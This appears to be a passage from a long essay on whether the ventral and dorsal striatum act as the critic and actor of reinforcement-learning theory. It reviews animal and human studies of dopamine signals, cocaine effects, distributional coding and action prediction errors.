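- A critic turns a state into a prediction of reward. Its cells should respond differently to cues that promise different amounts, and the responses should change when the promises do.
- It ignores the coming action. In the cage with two levers, the critic predicts 0.6 whether the rat is about to press the left lever or the right one.
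- It influences choice only by training the actor. Silencing or stimulating it just before a trained animal acts should make no difference to what the animal does on that occasion.
- In the standard model-free version, it uses stored values, which change only as the animal experiences what follows each state.

Failures on these points don't matter equally. Cells that predict reward imprecisely would still work as a critic, though a poor one. But if the ventral striatum pushes the animal into action, it does part of the actor's job, and premise 1 is wrong about the division of labour.

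### Cells that learn what a cue means

In *Cocaine Exposure Shifts the Balance of Associative Encoding*, Takahashi, Roesch and colleagues (2007) recorded from the ventral and dorsolateral striatum while rats learned about pairs of new smells. Responding brought sugar water after one smell and bitter quinine after the other, so the rats had to learn to hold back after the second. Once they had learned this, the researchers swapped which smell led to which outcome.

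In normal rats, cells in both the ventral and dorsolateral striatum came to fire differently to the two smells, and their responses switched when the smells' meanings switched. The ventral cells began to fire differently before the rats responded accurately, while the dorsolateral cells did so only as the rats became accurate. That order fits a critic that learns first and then trains an actor.

The ventral cells fired much more to the smell that predicted quinine, though a critic should give that smell the lower value. Cells can represent a quantity by firing less as it rises, so this doesn't rule out a value signal. But Takahashi and colleagues' 2008 paper describes quinine as the outcome with more motivational significance, which suggests that the cells may have responded to how much the outcome mattered.

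Ventral cells also don't always change first. *Dynamic encoding of action selection by the medial striatum* (2009) reports simultaneous recordings from the medial and ventral striatum of rats as the rewards attached to particular stimuli changed within a session. Medial cells changed their firing immediately, before the rats adjusted their behaviour, but ventral cells did not. *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons* (Daw, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in mice, ventral cells with D1 receptors became better at distinguishing rewarded from unrewarded cues as the animals' behaviour did, within a single session, while cells with D2 receptors changed little. If the mice were simply reacting to the reward they expected, prediction and behaviour ought to improve together, so this result fits a critic well enough, and better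 than the 2009 recordings do.

### Cocaine and the damaged critic

Some of the rats in the 2007 experiment had received cocaine one to three months before the recordings. Far fewer of their ventral cells than normal distinguished the two smells, and the ventral population as a whole never did. In the dorsolateral striatum, slightly more cells than normal responded to the smells, especially to the one that predicted sugar, and the responses to the two smells differed earlier in training. These rats learned the original meanings normally but adapted to far fewer of the swaps.

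The 2008 paper proposes two ways a damaged critic could produce this pattern. In the first, the critic gives every state the same value. The two predictions in the error formula then cancel, so the error equals the reward.

An actor can still learn from this signal when the outcome follows the action directly, as it did here. Learning may even be faster, because the critic's poor early estimates no longer interfere. In an earlier study, cocaine-treated rats learned their first pair of smells slightly faster than normal, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers had seen a similar improvement in rats with accumbens damage.

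A reward that the animal never comes to expect could also make a habit too strong. Suppose a rat responds to a smell 50 times and receives a reward of 1 each time. Its prediction of the reward and its preference for responding both start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the critic works, the error shrinks as the prediction approaches 1, and the preference ends just below 1. If the critic doesn't work, the error stays at 1 and the preference rises by 0.1 each time, to 5.

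Now the researchers swap the smells, and each response brings a punishment of −1. The rat with a working critic expects almost 1, so its first error is nearly −2, and its preference falls below zero after seven punished responses. The other rat's error is −1 each time, and its preference takes 50 punished responses to get back to zero. That could be why the cocaine-treated rats had trouble with the swaps.

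In the second proposal, cocaine damages the error signal itself. This would explain why the ventral cells failed to learn, but then the actor should have failed to learn too. To account for the normal learning, Takahashi and colleagues have to suppose that the rats learned some other way, perhaps through an automatic tendency to approach what predicts reward and withdraw from what predicts punishment.

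The first proposal is simpler, but a result from the same laboratory counts against it. In cocaine-treated rats, cells in the basolateral amygdala kept responding to the smells' old meanings after those meanings were swapped, and removing that structure restored normal performance. The cells' failure to update may therefore be the more direct cause of the impairment. Cocaine also reaches the whole brain, so the experiment could not isolate the ventral striatum. The task was too easy to show whether the actor depends on a critic, since each trial needed only one action. As the 2008 paper points out, a better test would require a sequence of actions before any reward, because an actor without a critic could not learn the early ones.

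There is better evidence that the ventral striatum affects learning in other brain regions. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes an experiment in which Willuhn and colleagues measured dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. Cues linked to the drug soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, but triggered it in the dorsolateral striatum only after long training. When the researchers first damaged the ventral striatum on one side of the brain, the dorsolateral response never developed on that side. Atallah, Lopez-Paniagua and colleagues (2007), in *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance*, conclude that rats need the ventral striatum to learn a rewarded skill. Both findings support the idea that the ventral striatum trains other regions, though neither shows that this is all it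 does.

### A prediction with a spread

Some ventral striatal cells seem to carry more information than the single average that a standard critic gives for each state. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Lowet, Zheng and colleagues trained thirsty mice with smells that predicted either no water, exactly 4 microlitres, or an even chance of 2 or 6 microlitres. The last two have the same average, so a standard critic would not distinguish them, and the mice licked equally in anticipation of both.

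The researchers recorded nearly 14,000 cells from the striatum of 12 mice. The pattern of activity across cells differed most between water and no water, and less between the certain amount and the gamble. Two smells predicted each outcome, and smells that predicted the same outcome produced more similar patterns than smells that predicted different outcomes, so the cells were not merely identifying smells. The patterns for the certain amount and the gamble differed most clearly in the lower and outer parts of the striatum, particularly the outer part of the accumbens shell.

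Lowet and his co-authors explain this with a method from machine learning called *distributional reinforcement learning*. The learner keeps many predictions for the same state. Each one rises at a rate α⁺ after a positive error and falls at a rate α⁻ after a negative error, and the two rates differ from one prediction to the next. For the gamble, a prediction V stops moving on average when its expected rises and falls balance:

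α⁺(6 − V) = α⁻(V − 2)

If the two rates are equal, V settles at 4, the true average. An "optimistic" prediction, with α⁺ three times α⁻, settles at 5, and a "pessimistic" one, with the ratio reversed, settles at 3. For the certain reward of 4 microlitres, all three settle at 4, so the spread among the predictions reflects the spread among the rewards.

Lowet and colleagues propose that D1 cells carry the optimistic predictions and D2 cells the pessimistic ones, and that D2 cells fire less as the prediction rises. They imaged the two cell types separately and found the differences this model predicts. In five mice, they also killed many of the dopamine cells that supply one side of the ventral striatum before training. On that side, the distinction between the certain amount and the gamble was weaker, as expected if dopamine trains the predictions.

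The distinction between water and no water remained, however. If dopamine trains the critic, the damage should also have impaired learning of the average. Enough dopamine cells may have survived, or information may have arrived from the other side of the brain. The researchers also suggest that learning an average may not require dopamine at all.

They call the ventral system a "distributional critic", and it meets the first requirement better than a standard critic would. The second and third requirements are harder to test with this task because the mice had no choices to make.

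### Cells that reflect the coming choice

When an animal has to choose, some ventral cells do respond to what it is about to do. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* reports recordings from 125 ventral striatal cells in two monkeys. The monkeys saw an object worth a certain reward and could accept it by releasing a button. One typical cell fired more for more valuable objects, but only if the monkey was going to accept. The paper describes this as a signal of *chosen value*, the worth of the option the animal takes.

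This seems to violate the second requirement, since a critic's estimate should come before the choice and not depend on it. A defender could reply that the decision itself changes the state. Once a monkey has settled on an object worth a lot of juice, the correct prediction is a lot of juice. If it has decided to wait for something else, the first object's value no longer matters to the prediction. A critic that took the decision into account would then behave just like this cell. This reply is reasonable and hard to refute with this experiment, because the monkeys valued the object, decided and moved in quick succession.

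A more direct test is whether cells follow the sum of two options' values or the difference between them. The sum indicates how good the situation is, which is what a critic evaluates, while the difference indicates which option to take. In a task where animals chose between sooner and later rewards, Cai, Kim and Lee found that 20% of ventral cells followed the sum and only 5%, no more than expected by chance, followed the difference. But *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons*, which describes that result, presents its own recordings as evidence that ventral cells represent the value of actions and help to compare options. The studies used different tasks, and offering the options one after the other may bring out comparison signals that another task does not.

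Firing that appears to represent value may also represent how hard the animal is about to try, because animals usually work harder for larger rewards. Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, separated the two with a threat. One smell signalled a large reward for a correct response, and another signalled a small one. A third signalled the small reward for a correct response but quinine for an error, as *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* explains. The threat gives a rat more reason to respond correctly without making the reward larger. A cell that represents value should therefore fire most for the large reward, whereas a cell that represents motivation should fire strongly for both the large reward and the threat.

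The researchers found both kinds of cell. A critic could use the value cells but not the motivation cells. Similar cells could also explain why the ventral cells in the cocaine experiment fired so much in response to the smell that predicted quinine.

### Acting on a prediction at once

The third requirement is the most important for the theory of desire, and the behavioural evidence against it is strong. The first evidence is that an animal that has learned to expect food after a cue will often approach the cue, even if approaching does nothing to produce the food. Psychologists call this a Pavlovian response because the expectation triggers it directly, without the animal having to learn that approaching brings a reward.

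In a procedure called *negative automaintenance*, approaching the cue cancels the food. Suppose a pigeon pecks at a lit disc on half the trials and gets food only on the others. Counting food as 1, a critic would predict 0.5. Each peck would then produce an error of −0.5 and each trial without a peck an error of +0.5, so an actor would soon learn not to peck. Yet according to *Safety out of control*, the Pavlovian response often persists, and the animal keeps losing food. An actor that learns from the critic's errors can't explain this. It makes sense if the prediction itself draws the animal to the cue, since the light keeps some value as long as the bird sometimes doesn't peck and gets fed.

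The same paper reviews evidence that connects this behaviour to the ventral striatum. Damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, or loss of its dopamine, impairs approach to learned cues. Dopamine in the accumbens also affects *vigour*, how intensely an animal performs a motivated behaviour. Drugs that block dopamine receptors can disrupt the expression of an association the animal has already learned. If dopamine only corrected predictions, blocking it should stop new learning but leave old responses alone until experience changed them.

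Many researchers describe the effect of such cues as *incentive salience*. A cue that predicts reward becomes attractive in itself, so the animal attends to it, approaches it and works harder for the reward. On this view, dopamine helps turn a prediction into wanting when the cue appears, whether or not it also contributes to learning.

Another experiment shows the direct influence especially clearly. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Separately, with no lever present, it learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenters then bring back the lever and play the tone, and the rat presses more. The actor could not have learned to press more during the tone, because the rat had never heard the tone with the lever present. The predicted reward must therefore affect the pressing without first training the actor. Psychologists call this *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, and it depends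 on both the accumbens and dopamine.

Lowet and colleagues used light to excite or inhibit either D1 or D2 cells in the outer part of the accumbens shell during the two seconds between the smell and the water. This changed the mice's licking before any water arrived. Inhibiting D2 cells, for instance, increased it. The pattern across smells matched what the model predicted if the mice licked according to the average of all their predictions and the light forced some of those predictions up or down.

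That result supports the view that these cells predict reward, but contradicts the view that they influence behaviour only through learning. But licking is an automatic response to expected water, so the experiment doesn't show that the same cells would affect a choice between two levers, the kind of decision the dorsal actor is supposed to make.

### Predictions that use a model

Daw and colleagues tested the fourth requirement, that a critic uses stored values, in the 2011 imaging study. Seventeen people made two choices on each trial. They first chose between two symbols, each of which led to its own pair of options 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair the rest of the time. They then chose between the two options in the pair they reached, and could win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so the participants had to keep learning through about 200 trials.

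The rare transitions separate the two kinds of learning. Suppose a participant picks symbol A, lands by chance on the pair that usually follows symbol B, and wins. A simple model-free learner repeats A, because A came before the win. A model-based learner takes into account that B leads to the winning option more often. If the win raises the value of that pair by 0.1, it adds 0.07 to the value of B and only 0.03 to the value of A, so the model-based learner becomes more likely to switch.

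The participants used both methods. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for the model-free method and 39% for the model-based one. The researchers then calculated a series of prediction errors from each method. The model-based series helped to explain the signal in the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain, even after they had accounted for the model-free series. People who relied more on the model in their choices also tended to have a stronger model-based component in the ventral signal, although the relationship accounted for only about 28% of the variation between them.

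A second analysis gave weaker support. At the start of each trial, activity in the right accumbens reflected whether the same choice had won last time, as model-free learning predicts. On average, it did not significantly reflect whether the win had followed a common or a rare transition. That effect varied between participants in line with their behaviour, so the model-based contribution seems real, but with 17 participants its size is uncertain.

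This is a problem for a model-free critic because its stored values cannot reflect that B became the better choice after the lucky win. Either the error signal used a prediction from somewhere else, or the ventral striatum itself has access to a model. The result also makes it harder to limit the critic to the brain's model-free system, as the careful version of premise 1 did.

Daw and colleagues suggest that the actor-critic design could be kept if the critic took some of its predictions from a model and used the resulting errors to train a model-free actor. The actor would then learn the choices that planning favours and could later make them without planning. They also caution that the scanner picks up signals from the cortex and local activity as well as the effects of dopamine, so the model-based part may not come from dopamine at all. Cooch (2014), in *Mechanisms of Valuation*, concludes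 that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, supplies some but not all of the model-based information in the ventral striatum. This supports the idea of a critic that receives some of its information from elsewhere.

The argument from precedent requires a part that predicts reward, however it makes its predictions, so a model-based critic would serve just as well. But the cortex would then do some of the predicting, and the ventral striatum would be only part of the critic.

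### Can the critic be one part of the region?

Defenders of the ventral critic can accept most of this evidence if they give up the idea that the whole region does one job. The usual proposal divides the nucleus accumbens. In the 2008 paper, Takahashi and colleagues propose that the core predicts general value, a single number for how good things look, while the shell predicts specific outcomes, such as sugar rather than grain. Goal-directed choice requires these specific predictions.

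Damage to the core and damage to the shell have different effects. A tone that predicts food can make a rat work harder in general, or it can specifically encourage the action that produces the same food. *Safety out of control* cites an experiment in which damage to the core eliminated the general effect and spared the specific one, while damage to the shell did the reverse. This suggests that the core represents whether something good is coming and the shell represents what it is.

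The division between core and shell doesn't isolate a pure critic, though. The general effect and approach to learned cues both depend on the core, and both are direct influences on behaviour. So the core, which best fits the role of critic, also makes animals act. The connections also suggest that neither part is a pure critic. A pure critic would need to reach only the cells that compute the error, but the core sends signals to the output structures of the basal ganglia, much as the dorsal striatum does, and the shell sends signals to deeper structures that help to produce unlearned behaviour such as feeding. Lowet and colleagues place their critic in the shell, which conflicts with the proposal that the core predicts value and the shell identifies outcomes.

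Takahashi and colleagues also suggest adding a Pavlovian actor to the usual scheme and locating it in the ventral striatum and the amygdala, alongside the predictions it uses. This fits the evidence better, but it means giving up the claim that the ventral striatum predicts while only the dorsal striatum acts.

It then matters whether the same ventral cells do both jobs. Bissonette and colleagues found separate value and motivation cells, which suggests that different cells do them. A critic and a Pavlovian actor could then be distinct systems within the same tissue, as striosomes and matrix might be. The light experiment in mice suggests more overlap, because exciting or inhibiting the types of cell that carried the predictions also changed the licking. But the light affected every D1 or D2 cell within its reach, so it could have altered one group that predicts water and another that drives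 licking.

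## Whether one dopamine signal trains both regions

In the actor-critic algorithm, the critic's predictions are used to compute the error δ, which corrects both the critic and the actor. If the dorsal striatum learns from some other signal, the ventral striatum's predictions don't train it, and the two regions don't form one actor-critic system, however well the ventral striatum predicts reward.

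### Why the shared error matters

The critic's predictions shape what the actor comes to pursue, because both learn from the same error. Suppose a rat can walk to a blue corner or a red one. Experimenters have often placed it in each corner and fed it there, and from this its critic has learned to value the blue corner at 0.8 and the red one at 0.1. The rat has never walked to either corner, and its critic values the starting point at 0.45. Walking to the blue corner then produces an error of +0.35 and walking to the red one an error of −0.35, so the actor comes to prefer blue. If the critic's two estimates were swapped, the same actor would come to prefer red.

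If the actor learns from an error of its own that depends only on how unusual each action was, it will strengthen whatever the rat happens to do most. The rat could end up always walking to the red corner while its critic still predicts more food in the blue one. It would be hard to call that prediction and that tendency two halves of one desire, as step 3 of the argument from precedent requires.

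The argument requires ventral predictions to contribute to whatever error trains the dorsal striatum. A single error broadcast everywhere would meet this condition, but so would two different errors that both depend on ventral predictions, even if different dopamine cells supplied the two regions.

### Does the anatomy allow a critic?

A critic has to send its predictions to the dopamine cells and receive the error back. Charles Gerfen had found two-way connections between striosomes and dopamine cells in rats, and the striosome model relied on them. But Joel and colleagues objected in 2002 that these connections involve only a small group of dopamine cells. In primates, nobody had shown that the striatal cells with two-way connections were in striosomes.

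Joel and her co-authors also found no other group of striatal cells with two-way connections to the whole dopamine system. Two reviews published in 2000, one by Haber, Fudge and McFarland and the other by Joel and Weiner, had concluded that the connections are asymmetric. The ventral striatum sends signals to most of the dopamine cells but receives dopamine from relatively few. The motor part of the striatum, mainly the putamen, receives dopamine from a larger region than it sends signals to.

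This asymmetry is a serious problem only if different dopamine cells carry different errors. If they all carry the same error, a critic can learn from a few of them, and the ventral striatum's wide output lets it influence the error everywhere, as a critic must. If the errors differ, the cells that correct the ventral striatum's predictions may not carry the error that trains the putamen.

The order in which signals reach the dopamine cells is harder to reconcile with the models. A striatal cell can inhibit a dopamine cell directly. It can also excite one indirectly, by inhibiting a cell in the ventral pallidum, for instance, that would otherwise inhibit the dopamine cell. The indirect effect has to cross at least two inhibitory connections, so it probably arrives later. At any moment, the direct route therefore carries the newer prediction, with a minus sign, and the indirect route carries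 the older one, with a plus sign. Leaving out the reward, the dopamine cells would compute

V(S) − V(S′)

when the algorithm requires V(S′) − V(S). If a light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, the correct error is +1, but this circuit would produce −1. The dopamine cells would fire less when the light came on, whereas real dopamine cells fire a burst.

The striosome model avoids the wrong sign by assuming that excitation through the subthalamic nucleus is quick and inhibition is slow. But Joel and colleagues cite evidence that the striatal cells on the subthalamic route belong to the matrix, not the striosomes. They conclude that one group of striatal cells is unlikely to supply both signals and that existing models of the critic conflict with known anatomy.

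They object to the proposed wiring, not to the algorithm. They had also simulated bees foraging for nectar and let the bees' learning rules evolve. Only one network design learned well, and its output resembled the critic's error. They allow that the ventral striatum may be part of the mechanism, since it strongly inhibits the dopamine cells and many of its own cells respond to reward. In one arrangement they consider, the emotional part of the prefrontal cortex excites the dopamine cells directly, which supplies V(S′). It also acts through the ventral striatum, whose delayed inhibition supplies −V(S). The signs would then be right, but the ventral striatum would be only one part of a critic that begins in the cortex.

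A later experiment weakens the timing objection. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, researchers stimulated D1 cells in the accumbens, the dorsomedial striatum and the dorsolateral striatum while recording dopamine release in each region. The dopamine response had two phases whichever region they stimulated. They conclude that the circuit turns the striatal signal into a difference between successive predictions.

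If so, the wiring can do the subtraction after all. But D1 cells in the dorsal striatum influenced dopamine in the same way as those in the ventral striatum, and the actor-critic algorithm doesn't use the actor's preferences to compute the prediction error. The dorsal striatum may therefore supply predictions of its own, as a critic would.

### The ascending loops

The asymmetric connections form a chain, which anatomists often describe as a spiral or a set of *ascending loops*:

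- The ventral striatum sends signals to the dopamine cells that supply it, and also to those that supply the caudate and the putamen.
- The caudate sends signals to some of the dopamine cells that supply it, and also to those that supply the putamen.
- The putamen sends signals only to some of the dopamine cells that supply it.

Influence can therefore pass from the ventral striatum to the putamen, either directly through the putamen's dopamine cells or by way of the caudate, but not easily in the other direction. A critic in the ventral striatum could train an actor in the dorsal striatum this way.

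The loops could also serve a different algorithm. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* models behaviour as a hierarchy. The top level represents a plan, such as making tea, and lower levels represent its steps, such as boiling the water. The top level learns quickly because it treats the whole plan as a single step. When the last step of a plan is complete, each lower level uses the value from the level above to compute its own error, which speeds up its learning. The loops carry these values down from ventral to dorsal regions.

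Each level in this model stores action values, as a Q-learner does, so none is purely a critic or purely an actor. The level with the most certain estimates controls behaviour. The ventral striatum would still train the dorsal striatum, but predicting and choosing would no longer be divided between them.

The model also shows how the levels could disagree. Cocaine raises dopamine by its chemical action, so the model adds a fixed amount to the error at every level, and this bias accumulates from the top level to the bottom. Suppose the top level values taking the drug at 10, and the bias adds 4 at each of three further levels, so that the bottom level values it at 22. If a punishment then lowers each value by 16, the top value falls to −6 while the bottom value stays positive, at +6. In the model, this disagreement explains why people with an addiction may keep seeking a drug that they no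 longer judge worth taking. Natural rewards add no such bias, so all the levels settle on the same value.

### A dorsal signal that develops late

Willuhn, Burgeno and colleagues (2012), in *Hierarchical recruitment of phasic dopamine signaling in the striatum*, tested the chain in the three-week cocaine experiment. For an hour a day, a rat could poke its nose into a port for a dose, and each dose came with a light and tone that lasted 20 seconds. Implanted electrodes measured dopamine ten times a second. In a second group, the researchers destroyed cells in the core of the accumbens on one side of the brain before training, then recorded from the dorsolateral striatum on both sides. The table gives the average change in dopamine, in nanomolar, during the seven seconds after a successful poke.

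| Recording site | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumbens core, undamaged rats | 7.77 | 5.96 | 2.99 |
| Dorsolateral striatum, undamaged rats | 0.14 | 3.10 | 2.24 |
| Dorsolateral striatum, intact side of damaged rats | −0.19 | 1.81 | 1.77 |
| Dorsolateral striatum, damaged side | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

If the dopamine cells sent one error signal to the whole striatum, both regions should have shown it from the first week. The dorsolateral striatum showed no detectable response that week, so the simplest version of the algorithm does not fit the data from these rats.

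The results support the ascending loops much better. On the damaged side, the dorsolateral response did not rise significantly above baseline in any week. Spontaneous dopamine release was similar on both sides, so the damage had not simply reduced release in general. Movement can't explain the signal, since the light and tone triggered it on their own and pokes into an inactive port did not.

The late signal also seems to affect what the rats do. When the researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the dorsolateral striatum in the third week, the rats made more pokes that could not bring cocaine. Blocking them in the first week did not have this effect.

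These findings fit a modified actor-critic in which ventral predictions gradually shape a separate dorsal error. However, the hierarchy of action values predicts the same late dorsal response and its dependence on the ventral striatum. The damage also removed everything the accumbens core does on that side, including its contribution to motivation, so the experiment can't show that the dorsal response depends on ventral reward predictions in particular. Cocaine is also an unusual reward because it acts on dopamine directly.

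*Cocaine Cue-Induced Dopamine Release in Recreational Cocaine Users* (Cox, Yau and colleagues, 2017) reported a dorsal response to cocaine cues in people who used the drug but were not addicted, so this response can appear before addiction in humans. The brain scans could not show whether it depends on the ventral striatum.

### One signal or several?

When animals work for ordinary rewards, the regions sometimes receive similar signals. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions*, recorded from the fibres that bring dopamine to the ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum while mice made decisions based on what they perceived and how much reward was at stake. The researchers were surprised to find similar activity in all three regions. At different moments of the task, it reflected the value of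 the stimulus, the mouse's confidence and the reward. This supports the idea that the regions receive a common type of error signal, though similar signals could still come from separate calculations.

In other tasks, the dopamine signals in the two regions differ. In *Dopamine axons in dorsal striatum encode contralateral visual stimuli and choices*, Moss, Zatka-Haas and colleagues (2021) gave mice a visual task with unequal rewards for the two sides. Dopamine fibres in the dorsomedial striatum responded to images and rewarded actions on the opposite side of the body, and to the images even when the mice had to keep still. The signals in the ventral striatum were qualitatively different. An error about the value of a state should not depend on which side of the brain is recorded, so the dorsomedial signal contains something more than that error.

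*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* reports that dopamine cells that probably supply the dorsolateral striatum fired more at reward than those that probably supply the dorsomedial striatum. The two groups did not differ significantly in their response to the cue. The comparison covers only 30 cells from 19 mice, divided among several target regions.

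Even if both regions receive the same dopamine signal, that signal may not be the critic's error. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another before either was associated with reward. Dopamine in both the accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum tracked errors in predicting these neutral cues, and later tracked errors in predicting reward. A standard critic would produce no error in the first stage, because every cue and outcome has a value of zero. If dopamine also carries errors about neutral events, a shared dopamine signal doesn't establish that errors in predicting *reward* train both regions.

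### An error about actions

In the tail, or rear end, of the striatum, dopamine appears to carry an error about the animal's actions rather than about reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, call it an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the system predicted it. If the action taken counts as 1 and the system gave it a probability of p, the error is 1 − p. A mouse that goes left after a certain sound half the time produces an error of 0.5 when it goes left. Once it goes left 90% of the time, the error is 0.1. The error makes the action more likely after the same sound, whether or not the action brought a reward.

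The researchers trained mice to choose a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high, and rewarded correct choices. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the hemisphere being measured, while dopamine in the ventral striatum responded strongly to reward. Changes in the task affected the two signals differently.

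| What changed | Movement response in the tail | Response in the ventral striatum |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse learned the task | Smaller | Larger to the cue |
| The mouse repeated its last choice for the same sound | Smaller | Larger to the cue, after correct choices |
| An unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound | Larger | Smaller to the cue |
| The reward was larger or smaller than expected | No significant change | Changed as a reward error would |

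These comparisons used six to nine mice for the tail and seven for the ventral striatum in the first three rows. The first result could have reflected changes in how the mice moved as they improved, but the decline remained after the researchers controlled for speed and turning angle.

They then triggered dopamine release in the tail while the mice made their choices. As a teaching signal should, the stimulation shifted the mice's choices toward the opposite side over a session without biasing the choice on the trial in which it occurred. The same stimulation in the ventral striatum had no significant effect on choices in this task. In another experiment, the researchers destroyed the dopamine cells that supply the tail, and the mice then learned more slowly and reached a lower peak performance.

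A system that only repeats its past actions can't discover which ones bring reward. In the researchers' simulations, it went on choosing left and right at random. They therefore combined it with an ordinary actor and critic:

1. The reward error trains the actor and the critic, and the actor begins to choose correctly.
2. Because the actor now makes the same choice after each sound, the action error strengthens that choice in the value-free system.
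3. Reward becomes predictable, the reward error shrinks, and the actor's preferences fade.
4. The value-free system takes control of the choice, while the critic keeps its prediction of reward.

Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time, as we would expect from this sequence.

This is a modified actor-critic, since the mouse needs the critic to learn the task. But once the mouse is trained, its actions no longer depend on current reward predictions. It chooses correctly because an actor once learned from the critic's error, and the value-free system now in control has copied that actor's habits. If the reward moved to the other port, the critic's prediction would fall, but the value-free system would keep choosing the old port until some other system changed the behaviour often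 enough to retrain it.

Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice because the recordings intended for the tail showed reward responses, which earlier studies had not found there. They checked the position of the recording fibres in six of the eight. Excluding recordings partly for this reason weakens the evidence that dopamine in the tail doesn't respond to reward, though the stimulation results don't depend on the exclusion. Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, which an action error doesn't explain.

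Also, the careful version of premise 1 places the actor outside the tail. The same researchers did find dopamine responses to reward just in front of the tail, in the rear part of the dorsolateral striatum. They suggest that movement-related dopamine signals may be action errors throughout the striatum, but they tested this only in the tail.

### Learning a policy without a critic

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, challenge the actor-critic account more directly. They argue that mice can learn a policy without first learning values. They assign the ventral striatum to the actor, and argue that dopamine there sets how much the mice learn from a trial, not the direction in which their behaviour changes.

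In their experiments, a tone sounded for half a second, and a drop of sweetened water arrived one second after it ended, whatever the thirsty mouse did. The mice learned to collect the water faster, partly by starting to lick before it came. A policy-learning model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a value-learning model with the same number of adjustable parameters. A more detailed version of the policy-learning model compares how quickly the water was collected with a prediction of performance from the policy network itself, so it needs no separate critic.

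Mice with larger dopamine responses to reward at the start ended up preparing less (r = −0.85), the opposite of what we would expect if dopamine were the error that taught them to prepare. With nine mice this is only suggestive, so the researchers also manipulated dopamine, roughly doubling the natural response to the water on certain trials. One group of mice received the extra dopamine when they had licked in advance, and another when they had not.

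The two accounts predict opposite results for the first group. A mouse that already licks in advance is doing nearly as well as it can, so chance variation mostly makes its performance worse than expected, and its errors are negative on average. Suppose the error on such a trial is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. The tendency to lick in advance changes by

0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02.

If extra dopamine doubles the learning rate, the change becomes −0.04, and the mouse learns to lick less. If dopamine is itself the error, the extra dopamine might raise the error from −0.2 to +0.3, so the change would be +0.03 and the mouse would learn to lick more. On trials without advance licking, performance is more often better than expected, so a higher learning rate should increase licking.

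The mice behaved as the learning-rate account predicts. Mice given extra dopamine after licking in advance came to lick less in advance than those given it after not licking (p = 0.002). The groups had only five and six mice, but standard value-learning models and a simple reinforcement model each predicted the wrong direction for at least one group.

A much stronger and longer stimulation reversed the result. Mice that received it after licking in advance came to lick more, as if the stimulation were a positive error. Strong stimulation also taught dopamine cells to respond to a new light that preceded it, whereas stimulation close to the natural level did not, even after about 750 trials. Coddington and colleagues note that many experiments have used stimulation this strong. Those experiments may show the effects of high dopamine levels rather than the effects of the dopamine released when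 an animal drinks.

These results are the best evidence from the dopamine studies for an actor that learns without a critic. If they apply generally, they would undermine premise 1 more than a regional difference would, because the ventral striatum would neither store the predictions nor supply the error that trains the actor. But the task was narrow. The water came whatever the mice did, and they only had to collect it quickly, so the results may not extend to choosing between two levers or carrying out a long series of actions before a reward. The researchers also had to change their model to explain the effects of strong stimulation.

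They leave open the possibility that the same circuits also learn values, and compare this combination to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that learned with separate policy and value networks. A mouse might then both predict water and tend to lick for it, even though the prediction had not trained the tendency.

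## Whether the dorsal striatum works as an actor

Premise 1 also requires the dorsal striatum to work as an actor, whatever signal trains it. A pure actor stores a preference for each action in each state and uses those preferences to select actions. It doesn't store how much reward an action will bring, because predicting reward is the critic's job. If the dorsal striatum is a pure actor, silencing it should disrupt choice immediately, and preventing its connections from changing should stop the animal from learning what to do. Its cells should reflect which action the animal favours, not how much reward that action will bring.

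### Silencing the region during training and afterwards

Atallah and colleagues tested whether rats need the dorsal striatum to learn a choice, to carry it out, or both. Their rats ran down a Y-shaped maze to one of two boxes with scented sand on the floor. If a rat entered the box that smelled of cocoa, it got half a piece of breakfast cereal. If it entered the cumin box, it got nothing, and the researchers moved it to the cocoa box to eat. The boxes changed sides unpredictably, so the rat had to follow the smell. The rats had 20 training trials a day for three days, then a 20-trial test on the fourth day.

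The researchers injected muscimol or AP-5 into either the ventral or the dorsal striatum of rats. Muscimol temporarily silences cells, while AP-5 lets them fire but blocks one of the main ways their connections change during learning. Some rats received a drug before every training session and took the test without it, while others received it only before the test.

| Treatment | Ventral striatum: choices at the test | Dorsal striatum: choices at the test |
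|---|---|---|
| Silenced during training only | Poor | Close to normal |
| Learning blocked during training only | Poor | Normal |
| Silenced at the test only | Mildly impaired | Mildly impaired |
| Learning blocked at the test only | Normal | Not tested |

On the third day of training, rats whose dorsal striatum had been silenced with muscimol chose the cocoa box 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The next day, without the drug, they chose it 83% of the time. They chose correctly on 87% of that day's first five trials, just like the control rats, so they must have learned the task earlier. Another group also received muscimol before the fourth day's test. Those rats did badly on all four days, then reached 79% on a fifth day without the drug.

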